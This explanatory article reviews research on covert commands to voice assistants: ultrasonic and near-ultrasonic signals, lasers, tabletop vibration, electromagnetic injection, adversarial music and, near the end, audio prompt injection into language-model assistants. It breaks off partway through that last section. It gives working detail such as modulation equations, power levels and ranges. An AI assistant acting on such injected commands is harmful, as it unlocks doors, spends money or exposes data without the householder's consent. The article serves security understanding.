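# Covert voice commands and user consent: how assistants can be made to act on signals people cannot perceive

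## How a voice assistant turns sound into action

A voice assistant is software that listens for speech, interprets it and carries out actions such as making calls, buying things or unlocking a door. Widely used examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini for Home. They run on devices such as phones, speakers, wall displays, televisions and cars. Speaking to a device is quick and leaves the hands free, but the device acts on whatever its microphone and software turn into a valid command, even if it does not come from a person in the room.

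Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent commands to phones, smart speakers and a car by ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, used laser light to send commands from up to 110 metres away. Commands like these are covert because the assistant acts on them but the people present do not perceive them as commands. They raise a question about consent as well as security. A householder who sets up an assistant agrees in advance to some of what it does, but it is not obvious whether that agreement covers an action nobody in the house requested.

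Following an ordinary command, "open the front door", from sound in the air to the lock helps show where a covert command can enter.

### From air pressure to numbers

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz) or thousands of hertz (kilohertz, kHz). People can hear frequencies from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but the upper limit falls with age. A child may hear a tone of 18 or 19 kHz that adults miss, so Zhang and colleagues kept their signals above 20 kHz, in the ultrasound range.

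When someone says "open the front door", the pressure wave passes through a small hole in the device's casing to the microphone. Most phones and smart speakers use a MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical system) microphone, a tiny mechanical sensor on a chip. It contains a flexible membrane next to a fixed plate, which together form a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The wave bends the membrane, which changes the capacitance, and a circuit converts that change into a varying voltage. The rest of the assistant receives only this voltage, which does not directly identify whether it was produced by a person's voice, a loudspeaker or something other than sound.

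An amplifier then strengthens the voltage, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the audible range. Finally, a converter samples the signal, measuring the voltage at regular intervals and storing the results as numbers. Zhang and colleagues give 44,100 measurements a second as the typical rate. Sampling can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, here 22.05 kHz. A higher frequency would be recorded as a false lower one (a 30 kHz tone would look like a 14.1 kHz tone), so the filter has to come before the converter.

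The filter is meant to keep ultrasound from reaching the software, but it comes after the microphone and amplifier, so it removes only what is still ultrasonic by then. Real microphones are nonlinear, which means their output contains some frequencies that were absent from the incoming sound. If any of these new frequencies fall in the audible range, the filter passes them just as it passes speech.

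### From the wake word to the lock

Assistants interpret only some of the sound they pick up. The systems that Zhang and colleagues described in 2017 processed commands only after being activated by a button or a wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Amazon's Echo speaker accepted "Alexa" in any voice that was loud and clear. Siri had to be trained by its user and was designed to accept "Hey Siri" only from that person. After activation, both kinds of system typically recognized commands from any speaker, so any check on the speaker's voice applied only to the wake word.

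To recognize speech, the software discarded stretches of sound too weak to identify and reduced the rest to numerical features describing how the sound's energy was spread across frequencies from moment to moment. A statistical model, usually running on the company's servers, then found the words that best fitted those features.

The software must still interpret the words "open the front door" as an action (unlock) and an object (the lock that the household has named "front door"). It can then send a request to the lock, often through the lock maker's online service, which the owner linked to the assistant during setup. The request contains none of the original audio, so the lock receives the same valid instruction from a linked account whether the original signal was speech or a laser beam. The lock draws back the bolt and reports its new state, and the assistant responds in synthetic speech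 with a short sentence such as "the front door is unlocked."

Many commands run through this chain without a pause. Sugawara and colleagues gave the example of "open the garage door", which opens the door at once. Companies have usually been more careful about unlocking front doors. When Alexa first gained this ability, Consumer Reports wrote that Amazon left it off by default. Owners had to re-enter their account password and set a PIN, then speak the PIN each time they unlocked the door. The lock maker eufy still describes this exchange in *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa*, where Alexa asks for a four-digit PIN and the door unlocks if it is correct.

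Apple instead requires users to unlock their own device, such as a phone, before Siri will unlock certain accessories, according to its support page *Control your home with Siri*. iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* reported a similar rule for Apple's HomePod speaker, which at the time could not tell one voice from another.

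It is less clear whether Google's assistant can operate locks by voice. The lock maker Nuki says customers currently cannot lock or unlock its products by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and a limitation around PINs. But eufy describes unlocking through Google's assistant with a spoken code. Support may differ between locks, or one company's page may be out of date.

### Assistants built on language models

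In the 2017 systems, developers defined the accepted commands and their actions in advance, and any other request failed. Current assistants interpret requests with a large language model, an AI model that learns to understand and produce language from very large amounts of text. The model typically receives the request, some of the earlier conversation and a description of the tools it can use, such as one that unlocks a door and one that sends a message. It then selects the tools and fills in the details.

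Amazon, Google and Apple all describe assistants that use AI models. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* explains that Alexa+, the current version of Alexa, uses language models from Anthropic and Amazon's own Nova family. It also uses what Amazon calls "experts", which are bundles of software and instructions that each handle one type of task. Google writes in *Gemini for Home* that the assistant runs on the same models as its other Gemini products. Apple (2026) describes a "system orchestrator" that connects the new Siri, called Siri AI, to a searchable index and a toolbox of app functions, with models running partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers.

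A language model can work from a conventional speech recognizer's transcript, or a large audio-language model can take the sound directly as input and answer or act on it. The difference matters for covert commands because a transcript lets engineers check what the system recognized. An audio-language model need not produce a transcript, and background voices, music and tone can all influence its response. Apple, in its announcement, and Google, on its product pages, do not specify which arrangement their assistants use.

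Voice assistants now accept a wider range of sounds as commands. Google advertises its assistant with the words "No memorized phrases, no careful wording". That helps ordinary users, but it presumably also helps anyone trying to issue a command without the user noticing, since an imperfect version of the command may now work. One sentence can also trigger several actions. In principle, a model that takes account of context could question a strange request that older software would have carried out, but this would depend on how reliably the model interpreted the context.

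### What Alexa, Gemini and Siri can do in late 2026

Amazon introduced Alexa+ in 2025, and its *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa* lists the assistant as free for Prime members. Alexa+ controls household devices, including locks, which the home-security company Ring says customers can lock and unlock by voice. Engadget reports that it also connects to outside services, including Ticketmaster, Uber, Grubhub and OpenTable, and can use websites and complete tasks in the background. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon added Amazon Wallet, for purchases by voice, and support for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside services. Early users complained of inconsistency, delays and mishearing, according to Engadget.

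Alexa now takes some actions without a command. Neowin's *Amazon unveils next-gen AI-powered Echo devices built for Alexa+* describes Echo devices that combine audio, cameras, ultrasound and other sensors so Alexa can, for example, notify users when a particular person enters a room.

Gemini for Home remains in early access. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists 20 countries and ten languages. The free version controls devices, plays media, and creates and edits calendar events, notes and reminders. Subscribers on the highest plan can also ask what their cameras recorded. When a household switches from the older Google Assistant, everyone in the home gets Gemini immediately, and the household cannot switch back. An optional setting, Continued Conversation, keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer, so a command given in that time does not need the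 wake word "Hey Google".

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, according to its list of newsroom posts. It searches a user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen, and acts across apps, for example by drafting an email or sharing a set of pictures. NDTV Profit's *What's Apple iOS 27.2 Update All About* (2026) reports that by late October it worked in six languages and had a new setting that lets users choose which apps Siri can access. Apple also launched HomeView, a screen for the wall or table, in October. FutureFive's *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI* (2026) describes using it to lock doors by touch or voice. Apple does not sell HomeView in the European Union because Siri AI is not yet available on its phones and tablets there, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub*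 (2026).

Apple's explanation for that absence, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), lists what an assistant with full access to a phone could do: read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app. Apple adds that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal personal data and to alter files and settings without the user's consent. The company was arguing against a European rule that would open its phones to rival assistants, and it cites no particular research, so its warning calls for some caution. The list is still a useful guide to what an attacker could do once an assistant accepts a command.

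### Four questions about one command

When an assistant receives "open the front door", there are four separate things one might want to know:

- Activation: did anyone address the assistant?
- Authentication: who gave the command?
- Authorization: may that person, or an assistant acting for them, have this done?
- Consent: did the user agree to it?

Whether someone addressed the device, who spoke, and whether that person may give the command are separate questions that are easy to confuse. If a character in a television drama says the wake word and the assistant starts to listen, this is a false activation, because nobody addressed the device. A visitor calling through an open window does address it, but may have no right to enter. A voice match, which checks whether a voice resembles an enrolled user's, might correctly identify a ten-year-old whose parents do not allow the child to unlock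 the door. Authentication then succeeds, but authorization should fail.

An owner who is free to use an assistant and deliberately addresses it may still not have agreed to what it does. Sugawara and colleagues describe "skill squatting", in which an attacker publishes an add-on whose name sounds like that of a legitimate one. When the owner asks for the legitimate add-on, the assistant mishears the name and opens the attacker's instead. Consent may be a standing permission, given in advance for a class of actions, or a confirmation, in which the assistant asks for approval before carrying out a specific action.

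Products often use one test to settle several of these questions, or leave some unanswered. A spoken PIN shows that the speaker knows four digits, and the system infers both identity and permission from that. Sugawara and colleagues found in tests that many products had no authentication, or had faulty authentication that let an attacker try PINs until one worked. They argue that these products instead relied on the assumption that anyone close enough for the device to hear was a legitimate user, and that walls and locked doors kept everyone else out.

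A voice assistant doesn't always need to check a user's identity. Guests can use a light switch without proving who they are, and a household may want the same for a voice-controlled lamp. Google lets household managers decide whether people without a voice match, including guests and children, may search the camera history. FutureFive reports a stricter rule on HomeView, where personal content appears only when the device recognizes an enrolled face and that person's phone or tablet is nearby and recently unlocked.

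### How a command escapes the people present

An inaudible command travels on a signal people cannot hear, such as ultrasound or light. Someone might still notice a visible laser spot, so Sugawara and colleagues also considered infrared lasers, whose light is invisible.

Other covert commands use audible sound. An attacker may alter music or speech so slightly that listeners notice only the song or the sentence, while the software detects an instruction. Or listeners may plainly hear a noise but be unable to make out words in it. Zhang and colleagues refer to earlier experiments with distorted commands of this second type, and point out that they were conspicuous even though researchers called them "hidden". Both types are hidden-audio commands, because software detects an instruction that listeners miss.

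Finally, a command in ordinary, clearly audible speech may still go unnoticed because the people at home are asleep, in another room or not paying attention. Sugawara and colleagues mention malicious phone apps that played synthetic spoken commands to nearby assistants without any special permission from the phone's operating system. Whether such a command counts as covert depends on the circumstances as much as on the sound, since the same recording would be obvious to someone sitting beside the phone.

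Most of the cases here are better described as signal injection than as side channels or covert channels, two computer security terms that often come up in this connection. Signal injection means making a sensor register something that did not happen. Ultrasonic and laser commands are the clearest examples, since the microphone outputs a speech signal when nobody spoke. With altered music, the microphone records the sound accurately, but the software then misinterprets it. A covert channel is a route by which two parties communicate although the system's rules forbid it. A side channel, strictly speaking, is an unintended leak of information, as when a chip's power consumption reveals a secret key. Information can also leak during a voice command attack. Sugawara and colleagues point out that an attacker who can see the device's indicator lights can tell whether it accepted the command.

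## Commands sent by ultrasound, light and electromagnetic signals

If a smart speaker's activity log shows that it received the command "open the front door" while everyone in the house was asleep, the owner might conclude that somebody nearby said it. The owner would be assuming that a microphone registers speech only when a person or a loudspeaker has produced speech that people could hear, which is usually true.

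Ultrasound, light or an electromagnetic field can make a microphone or its wiring produce a voltage like the one speech would produce. The recognition software can then transcribe the command correctly even though people in the room heard nothing. When Sugawara and colleagues aimed lasers at speakers without screens, they confirmed each success by finding the words of the command in the account's log.

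### How ultrasound turns into speech

A perfect microphone would output only a scaled copy of the incoming sound. The nonlinearity of a real one adds a small part that depends on the square of the sound:

output = As + Bs²

Here s is the incoming sound at a given moment, and A and B are constants that describe the microphone and its amplifier. Real devices also add terms in s³ and higher powers, but these are normally much weaker. The squared term is the main source of the new frequencies that ultrasonic commands rely on.

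To exploit this, an attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall in the pattern of a recorded command. AM radio carries speech on radio waves in the same way. The transmitted sound is

s = (1 + m)cos(2πft)

where f is the frequency of the ultrasonic tone (the carrier), t is time, and m is the recorded command, scaled to stay between −1 and 1. All the energy in this sound lies close to f, so people hear nothing if f is high enough.

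Inside the microphone, squaring gives (1 + m)²cos²(2πft). Since cos²x equals 1/2 + (1/2)cos 2x, the result splits into two parts. One lies around twice the carrier frequency, even further above the range of hearing. The other no longer contains the carrier at all:

B(1 + m)²/2 = B(1/2 + m + m²/2)

The device's low-pass filter removes the part at twice the carrier frequency and the term As, which is still ultrasonic. Three terms remain. The 1/2 is a steady offset that carries no sound, the m is the original command at ordinary speech frequencies, and the m²/2 is distortion.

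A pure tone shows how large the distortion is. If m is a 2 kHz tone and the carrier is at 30 kHz, the sound in the air consists of tones at 28, 30 and 32 kHz, all of them inaudible. The microphone's output then contains the following:

| Part of the output | Frequency | Amplitude | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the incoming sound (As) | 28, 30 and 32 kHz | A/2, A and A/2 | Removed |
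| Steady offset | 0 | 3B/4 | Carries no sound |
| Recovered tone (Bm) | 2 kHz | B | Kept |
| Distortion (from Bm²/2) | 4 kHz | B/4 | Kept |
| Part around twice the carrier | 56 to 64 kHz | Various | Removed |

The 2 kHz tone is the difference between neighbouring tones in the air (30 − 28 and 32 − 30), and the 4 kHz tone is the difference between the outer two. The 4 kHz tone is distortion, with a quarter of the amplitude of the recovered 2 kHz tone and so one sixteenth of its power. Speech contains many tones, so squaring it produces many more sums and differences, but the command usually stays strong enough for software to recognize.

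Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on two bare microphones, a MEMS microphone and an older type taken from a headphone. They sent a 2 kHz signal on a 20 kHz carrier, and the 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both. They then played a synthetic voice saying "hey" through an ordinary loudspeaker and an ultrasonic one, and recorded each with a phone. On a standard measure of how far a recording departs from the original, the ordinary version scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic version 7.6, just under the limit of 8 that recognition systems typically accept.

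The squared term also explains why these attacks need intense sound. Halving the amplitude of the incoming ultrasound reduces the recovered command to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 decibels at 10 cm from their ultrasonic speaker, far more intense than conversation at around 60 decibels. People do not hear the ultrasound because its frequency is too high.

### Ultrasound through the air

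In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognition systems on 16 device models, including phones, tablets, laptops, a watch, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. The researchers counted a command as successful only if the system recognized every word. By this standard, inaudible commands worked on every model except the iPhone 6 Plus, and inaudible wake words worked on every device that could be woken by voice, including that phone.

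The attack's range varied widely between devices. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from up to 175 cm away and an Echo from 165 cm, but an iPhone 6s accepted them only within 4 cm. The iPhone 6 Plus responded to the wake word only within 2 cm. All three iPhones ran Siri, so the researchers attributed most of the variation to differences in microphones, amplifiers and filters. Two identical iPhone SEs gave similar results, which suggests that an attacker could study one unit and apply the findings to another of the same model.

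Background noise also affected the results. An Apple Watch carried out an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode every time when recorded office noise was playing, but only 30% of the time with street noise, although the shorter wake word still worked in 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used laboratory equipment. A portable transmitter built around a phone had a maximum range of 27 cm.

Speakers are nonlinear too, which limits how far an attacker can reach by using a more powerful one. At high power, a speaker squares its own signal and emits the command as audible speech, which reveals the attack. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) showed that dividing the signal among many speakers avoids this problem.

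Their idea follows from the equations above. If one speaker emits only the carrier, cos(2πft), and another emits only m·cos(2πft), neither can recreate the command by squaring its own signal, because the first produces a steady offset and the second produces m²/2. The microphone receives both sounds, squares their sum and recovers m.

This still left m²/2 leaking from the second speaker, and people could hear it at high power. Roy and colleagues therefore split the voice into narrow frequency bands and played them through different speakers. Squaring a narrow band produces mostly very low frequencies, which people hear poorly. With an array of 61 small speakers, the leaked sound stayed 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing, compared with almost 5 decibels above it without the split.

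Later papers disagree about how far this attack reached. Sugawara and colleagues give 7.62 metres, while a table in a 2023 study of inaudible commands lists 11.89 metres. The original paper, by Roy and colleagues, supports the lower figure and does not contain the higher one. They state a range of 25 feet (7.6 metres) and report that wake words succeeded half the time at an average of 24 feet. Their longest distances were 27 feet (8.2 metres) for Siri on an iPhone and 30 feet (9.1 metres) for a Samsung phone.

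The distances were also for open space. The attack worked inside a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but it failed when doors and windows were closed because they weakened the ultrasound too much. Roy and colleagues thought more power might overcome this, but left the question open.

### Ultrasound through a tabletop

Sound also travels through solids, often with less loss than in air. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this to send commands to phones lying on a table. A small vibrating disc attached to the underside of the table sent ultrasonic waves through the tabletop in all directions. The waves passed through the phone's body to its microphone, where the squared term recovered the command as before.

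To check that the sound was not reaching the phone through the air, the researchers blocked its microphone opening with cotton and tape. An ultrasonic command sent through the air then failed, but one sent through the table still worked. The phone's position and orientation made little difference. In tests at eight angles, phones recognized at least 90% of commands.

The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones. The exceptions were a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, both with curved backs. To test whether software was protecting the Samsung, Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on it and on a Xiaomi phone that had responded. Again, only the Xiaomi responded, so they concluded that the shape and materials of the Samsung's body were the likely cause.

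The attack's success depended on the table as well as the phone. On a long, narrow strip of aluminium, a command reached a phone at the far end, 30 feet (9.1 metres) away. Commands also crossed the full width of a steel tabletop (95 cm) and a glass one (85 cm). On medium-density fibreboard, which is common in cheap furniture, the range fell to between 42 and 50 cm. The attack failed on a plastic tabletop.

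Part of the reason is that sound crosses easily between materials with similar acoustic impedance, which depends on a material's density and the speed of sound in it. Where the impedances differ, much of the sound reflects back. Yan and colleagues calculated that at least 84% of the wave's energy would pass from an aluminium or glass table into a phone body made of either material, compared with at most 46% from a fibreboard table.

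Room noise affected these commands less than airborne ones because the signal's energy stayed mainly in the table. With noise as loud as a busy restaurant, a phone still carried out 80% of commands. A microphone hidden under the table also let the researchers hear the assistant's replies and respond to them. In one demonstration, they turned a phone's volume down and then had it read out a passcode from a text message.

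All of this requires someone to hide equipment under the table beforehand. A visitor, a colleague or a previous hotel guest might be able to do this, but a stranger in the street could not.

### Commands from the user's own speakers

In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that an attack could work without an attacker or special equipment near the device. They hid commands in sound played by the victim's own phone, computer or television, for example from an app, web page or online video.

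Ordinary speakers cannot produce the signals used in the earlier attacks, because the usual sampling rate of consumer audio equipment limits their output to about 22 kHz. Xia and colleagues treated sound above 16 kHz as inaudible to most people if kept below a certain loudness, which left a band only 6 kHz wide. Speech with frequencies up to 6 kHz would not fit in that band, because the modulation described above spreads it equally above and below the carrier, taking up 12 kHz.

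The lower half is unnecessary. In the example of the 2 kHz tone, the carrier and the tone 2 kHz above it are enough, because the microphone still produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Xia and colleagues therefore sent the carrier with only the upper half of the signal, which fits in the available band.

The researchers tested this on 17 devices. Commands worked on 16 of them when the sound came from a separate device, and on 10 when it came from the target's own speaker. They attributed the failures to poor speakers or to too much distance between a device's speaker and its microphone.

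When a device plays the attack through its own speaker, the command also has to be short. Assistants mute or turn down their speakers after detecting the wake word, so that they can pick up the user's voice. The shortest delay Xia and colleagues measured before this happened was 0.77 seconds, so a command had to finish within that time to work reliably across the assistants they tested. Many commands useful to an attacker are short enough, including one to open a door. Length varies by language, though, and a text message command that fitted in English, Chinese and French was too long in Spanish.

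The range between devices depended mainly on the speaker. A Samsung television reached one phone from 4.6 metres and an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres, while phone speakers usually worked only within a few centimetres. Commands from a separate device succeeded in 40% of attempts in noise typical of a café and 90% in office noise.

Audio compression also blocked some commands. The MP3 format tends to discard sound above 16 kHz, because few listeners miss it. Devices running Siri did not respond to commands saved as MP3 files, but those running Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana did. Xia and colleagues explain that the wake words for those three assistants need a narrower range of frequencies, so compression removes less of the signal.

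These commands are less certain to be inaudible than true ultrasound. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people may hear them, and Zhang and colleagues had stayed above 20 kHz for this reason. A household with children might notice a faint, high-pitched noise, although nobody would recognize it as speech.

### Why the iPhone 6 Plus resisted

The iPhone 6 Plus stood out in the 2017 tests for its resistance to inaudible commands, and it also resisted both versions of the 2023 attack. Zhang and colleagues cited its microphone as a good example of such resistance but did not explain what made it different.

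Xia and colleagues compared the iPhone 6 Plus with an iPhone X by playing an 18 kHz tone to both phones at increasing levels and measuring the output. A microphone behaves linearly, and creates no new frequencies, as long as its output rises in proportion to its input. The iPhone X stopped behaving linearly at about 73 decibels, while the iPhone 6 Plus remained linear up to about 115 decibels.

They concluded that the microphone in the older phone, the iPhone 6 Plus, has a low-gain amplifier, which strengthens the signal relatively little. Amplifiers distort most when their output approaches the highest voltage they can produce, and a low-gain amplifier rarely gets that close. Inaudible commands at 75 to 80 decibels could therefore affect the iPhone X but not the iPhone 6 Plus. The explanation also fits the earlier result that Zhang and colleagues woke the iPhone 6 Plus only with very intense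 ultrasound from 2 cm away.

The measurements support this explanation well, although Xia and colleagues inferred the low gain from the phone's behaviour and do not report examining the amplifier. Other devices may have sources of nonlinearity besides the amplifier. Zhang and colleagues found the effect in a microphone's output before the signal reached the separate amplifier on its circuit board.

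Yan and colleagues list an iPhone 6 Plus among the phones they controlled through a tabletop, so a strong enough signal arriving by another route could still overcome the phone's resistance.

The iPhone 6 Plus also responded poorly to quiet speech. When Xia and colleagues played an audible command at the level of a soft voice from 50 cm away, the phone woke in 10% of attempts and never carried out the command, while the iPhone X and iPhone XR succeeded every time. A microphone that responds weakly to ultrasound may also respond weakly to its owner's voice. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be why Apple's later phones have more sensitive microphones, and they advise against using low-gain amplifiers as a defence.

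### Laser light

To send a command by light, the attacker points a laser at the microphone's opening and varies its brightness in the pattern of a recorded command. The microphone's output follows the brightness, so the attack does not depend on the squared term. When Sugawara and colleagues sent a 1 kHz tone this way, the microphone produced a 1 kHz tone with no noticeable distortion. Microphones responded to changes in brightness across the whole range of audible frequencies, and red and blue lasers worked about equally well.

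The researchers tested 17 devices, including smart speakers, a security camera, a thermostat, a tablet and several phones. A device passed only if it correctly recognized four different commands, each three times in a row. Every device passed at close range, with laser power between 0.5 and 60 milliwatts. One of Meta's Portal devices passed with Alexa, but its other assistant repeatedly failed to recognize the word "laser", so the researchers dropped one command from that assistant's test.

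The legal limit for consumer laser pointers in the United States is 5 milliwatts. At that power, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus accepted commands from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor available. At 60 milliwatts, which can injure the eyes, most of the smart speakers responded from at least 50 metres, an iPhone XR from 10 metres and two Android phones from 5 metres. Sugawara and colleagues found that some products sold as 5-milliwatt pointers were far more powerful than 60 milliwatts, so an ordinary buyer could get a laser that powerful.

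A Google Home Mini recognized 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, but only 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

After the corridor tests, the team tried a setup closer to a real attack. They placed a Google Home upright near a window in a fourth-floor office and aimed the laser at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The device accepted the commands even though the laser was no stronger than a legal pointer, wind shook the beam, and the light had to pass through a closed double-glazed window. Working through closed windows is a clear advantage over airborne ultrasound, which had failed to do so from much closer.

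An attacker using light needs a clear view of the device and must keep a small spot of light on a microphone opening, which took a telescope and a steady mount in the cross-building test. An opaque barrier, such as a wall or a thick curtain, would presumably stop the attack. Fabric covers on the devices did not stop it. Each device had several microphones, but lighting one of them was enough.

Researchers only partly understand why microphones respond to light. Sugawara and colleagues considered two explanations. In the photoelectric effect, light striking a chip releases electric charge and creates a small current, which the microphone's circuit could process as if it came from the membrane. In the photoacoustic effect, which Alexander Graham Bell discovered in 1880, light makes a material vibrate, so it could move the membrane directly.

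To separate the two effects, the researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts one at a time. The signal was strongest when the laser hit the chip, where less than 0.1 milliwatts was enough to overload the microphone. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, light aimed at it had no effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They concluded that the chip responds photoelectrically, and suggested that the membrane moves physically and that an ordinary attack probably uses both effects.

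A later poster by Sugawara and colleagues describes preliminary results in which several photoelectric and photoacoustic effects combine. The combination makes a complete fix harder, because shielding the chip from light would leave the membrane exposed.

### Electromagnetic fields and wireless chargers

Electromagnetic attacks can bypass the microphone's membrane. An electromagnetic field can induce a voltage in any wire. If the wire carries a microphone signal, a suitable field can add a voltage that resembles speech.

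In an early attack from 2015, Chaouki Kasmi and José Lopes Esteves sent commands to phones through the cables of plugged-in headphones, according to Zhang and colleagues. Xia and colleagues list the attack's range as 1.2 metres, and also list later work by Kasmi and Lopes Esteves in which the range depended on the length of a cable.

Wireless chargers can also be used to send covert commands, because they produce a magnetic field right beside the phone. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses weaknesses in chargers to create voice signals in a phone by magnetic induction. Its range is limited to 5 cm, but a phone on a charger is already that close. The attacker would need to interfere with the charger rather than get close to the phone while it is in use.

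Electromagnetic attacks have received less attention than those using ultrasound and light, and their known ranges are mostly short. They are the clearest counterexample to the idea that a microphone signal must begin with a sound. Unlike ultrasound, which makes the air vibrate, an electromagnetic field can produce the signal while the air is still.

### Tests on newer phones

Most of the devices in these studies are now old, and manufacturers could have changed their microphones since. The most useful later evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who tested ultrasonic commands through solid surfaces on six phones: an iPhone 12, an iPhone 13, a Samsung Galaxy S6, a Galaxy S24, a Huawei Mate X6 and a Google Pixel 3. The S24 and the Mate X6 went on sale in 2024, seven years after the first DolphinAttack results.

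Liu and colleagues also set out to improve on SurfingAttack. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts a spoken command on its way to the phone. Their system used the sound of the phone being put on the table to estimate how far away it was, then altered the command before sending it to cancel the expected distortion.

The phones' microphones evidently still turned ultrasound into speech, since the new method's median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8% across the phones. When the researchers repeated SurfingAttack, its median was no higher than 74%. Longer commands were harder, but the new method's median success rate was still above 82.8%.

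Depending on the tabletop material, the new method worked at least half the time at distances of up to 113 to 158 cm, and the repeat of SurfingAttack at up to 45 to 110 cm. Yan and colleagues had reached 9.1 metres, but on a strip of aluminium, which Liu and colleagues did not test. Both methods now worked through plastic, where SurfingAttack had originally failed. The type of plastic and its thickness may explain the difference.

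With a stronger signal, the new method succeeded in 84% of attempts through a 10 mm wooden board, but in only about 33% through a 20 mm board. A thick wooden table would therefore offer more protection than a thin one.

Liu and colleagues also repeated DolphinAttack from 50 cm away with various objects in between. It became less successful as the objects grew larger, whereas commands sent through the table were hardly affected. The experiments covered only phones, so they provide little evidence about current smart speakers and wall displays. They also did not include lasers.

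In *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues also used ordinary speakers in everyday devices to deliver long spoken prompts inaudibly to assistants built on large language models.

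## Commands hidden in ordinary sound

A hidden-audio command, unlike an inaudible one, travels in sound that people can hear, but they miss the instruction in it. The microphone records the sound correctly, and the error occurs when software interprets the recording.

An ordinary speaker can play a command hidden in ordinary sound, so the attacker needs no laser or ultrasonic transmitter. Some attacks do not need a speaker either, because a user who asks an assistant to summarize a recording gives it the file directly, including any commands an attacker has hidden there.

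### How a small change to the sound changes the output

Speech models often use sound measured 16,000 times a second, so two seconds of sound become 32,000 numbers. The model uses these to calculate the probability of each possible piece of text. Slightly altering one measurement barely changes the result. But an attacker who knows the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can work out whether raising or lowering each measurement would make the desired text more likely.

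A simplified example shows how much more effective chosen noise is than random noise. Suppose the score for the desired text were a weighted sum of 32,000 sound measurements, with weights of equal size, w, but differing signs. Random noise that moves each measurement up or down by ε would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about √32,000 × εw, or 179εw. If the attacker instead moves each measurement by ε in the direction that raises the score, the changes add up to 32,000εw, about 179 times the effect at the same amplitude. Real models are far more complicated than a sum, so attackers repeat the calculation many times and adjust the sound a little at each step.

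Researchers call the altered sound an adversarial example. Its maker has to balance success against audibility, which Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), express in this general form:

minimize L(f(x + δ), y) + α‖δ‖

Here x is the original sound, δ is the change, f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered sound, and y is the text the attacker wants. L measures how far the output is from y, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and α sets how much that size counts. Raising α reduces the audible noise but makes the command more likely to fail.

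The size of a change to a recording only roughly predicts whether people will notice it, because a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies. A change that is inaudible under a drumbeat may be obvious during a pause. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) therefore used the limits of human hearing to decide where to put the changes.

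### From garbled speech to music

In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Hidden Voice Commands*, which described sounds that people could not understand but devices interpreted as commands. Zhang and colleagues considered these sounds conspicuous. *Did you hear that?* (2018) makes the same criticism and argues that a stealthier attack would leave listeners thinking they had heard something harmless. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues add that such attacks often required detailed knowledge of a particular model.

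Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs. Speech recognition software recognized the commands when the songs were played aloud, even with background noise. According to *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), only 2.2% of participants in the CommanderSong listening test realized that the lyrics were different, while about 65% noticed abnormal noise.

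The same paper describes a similar test of six other altered clips. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the clip, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even when they could choose from a list of phrases, at most 8% picked the right one. Understanding the phrase matters more for consent than hearing a flaw, because a user who hears a crackle in a song can't tell from it that an assistant has just received a command.

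Attacks on commercial products were harder to disguise because the attacker could not see the model's weights and had to make larger changes to the audio. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier attack in which 46% of participants could identify the hidden commands, and another in which only 10.78% thought the audio sounded normal.

One method picks a passage of music dense enough to cover the command, then smooths out the abrupt peaks that attract attention. When played through the air to Gemini, Alexa and the Chinese assistant Doubao, the altered music had a reported success rate of 100%. In the listening study, 55.6% of participants could not tell it from ordinary music, and 10.37% detected speech in it. These results are the most direct evidence that hidden commands can work on widely used assistants, although over 40% of listeners could still tell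 that the music was unusual.

### AudioHijack

Attacking a conventional speech recognizer can only produce a false transcript, but attacking a large audio-language model can also influence what the model answers and does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this influence using a method they call AudioHijack. They presented their paper, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

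Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI model processes, so that the model treats them as the user's. Attackers do this with text in messages and links, and in AudioHijack they do it with a recording, such as a meeting the user wants transcribed or a song the user wants identified. The attacker can alter the recording but cannot see or change the user's request.

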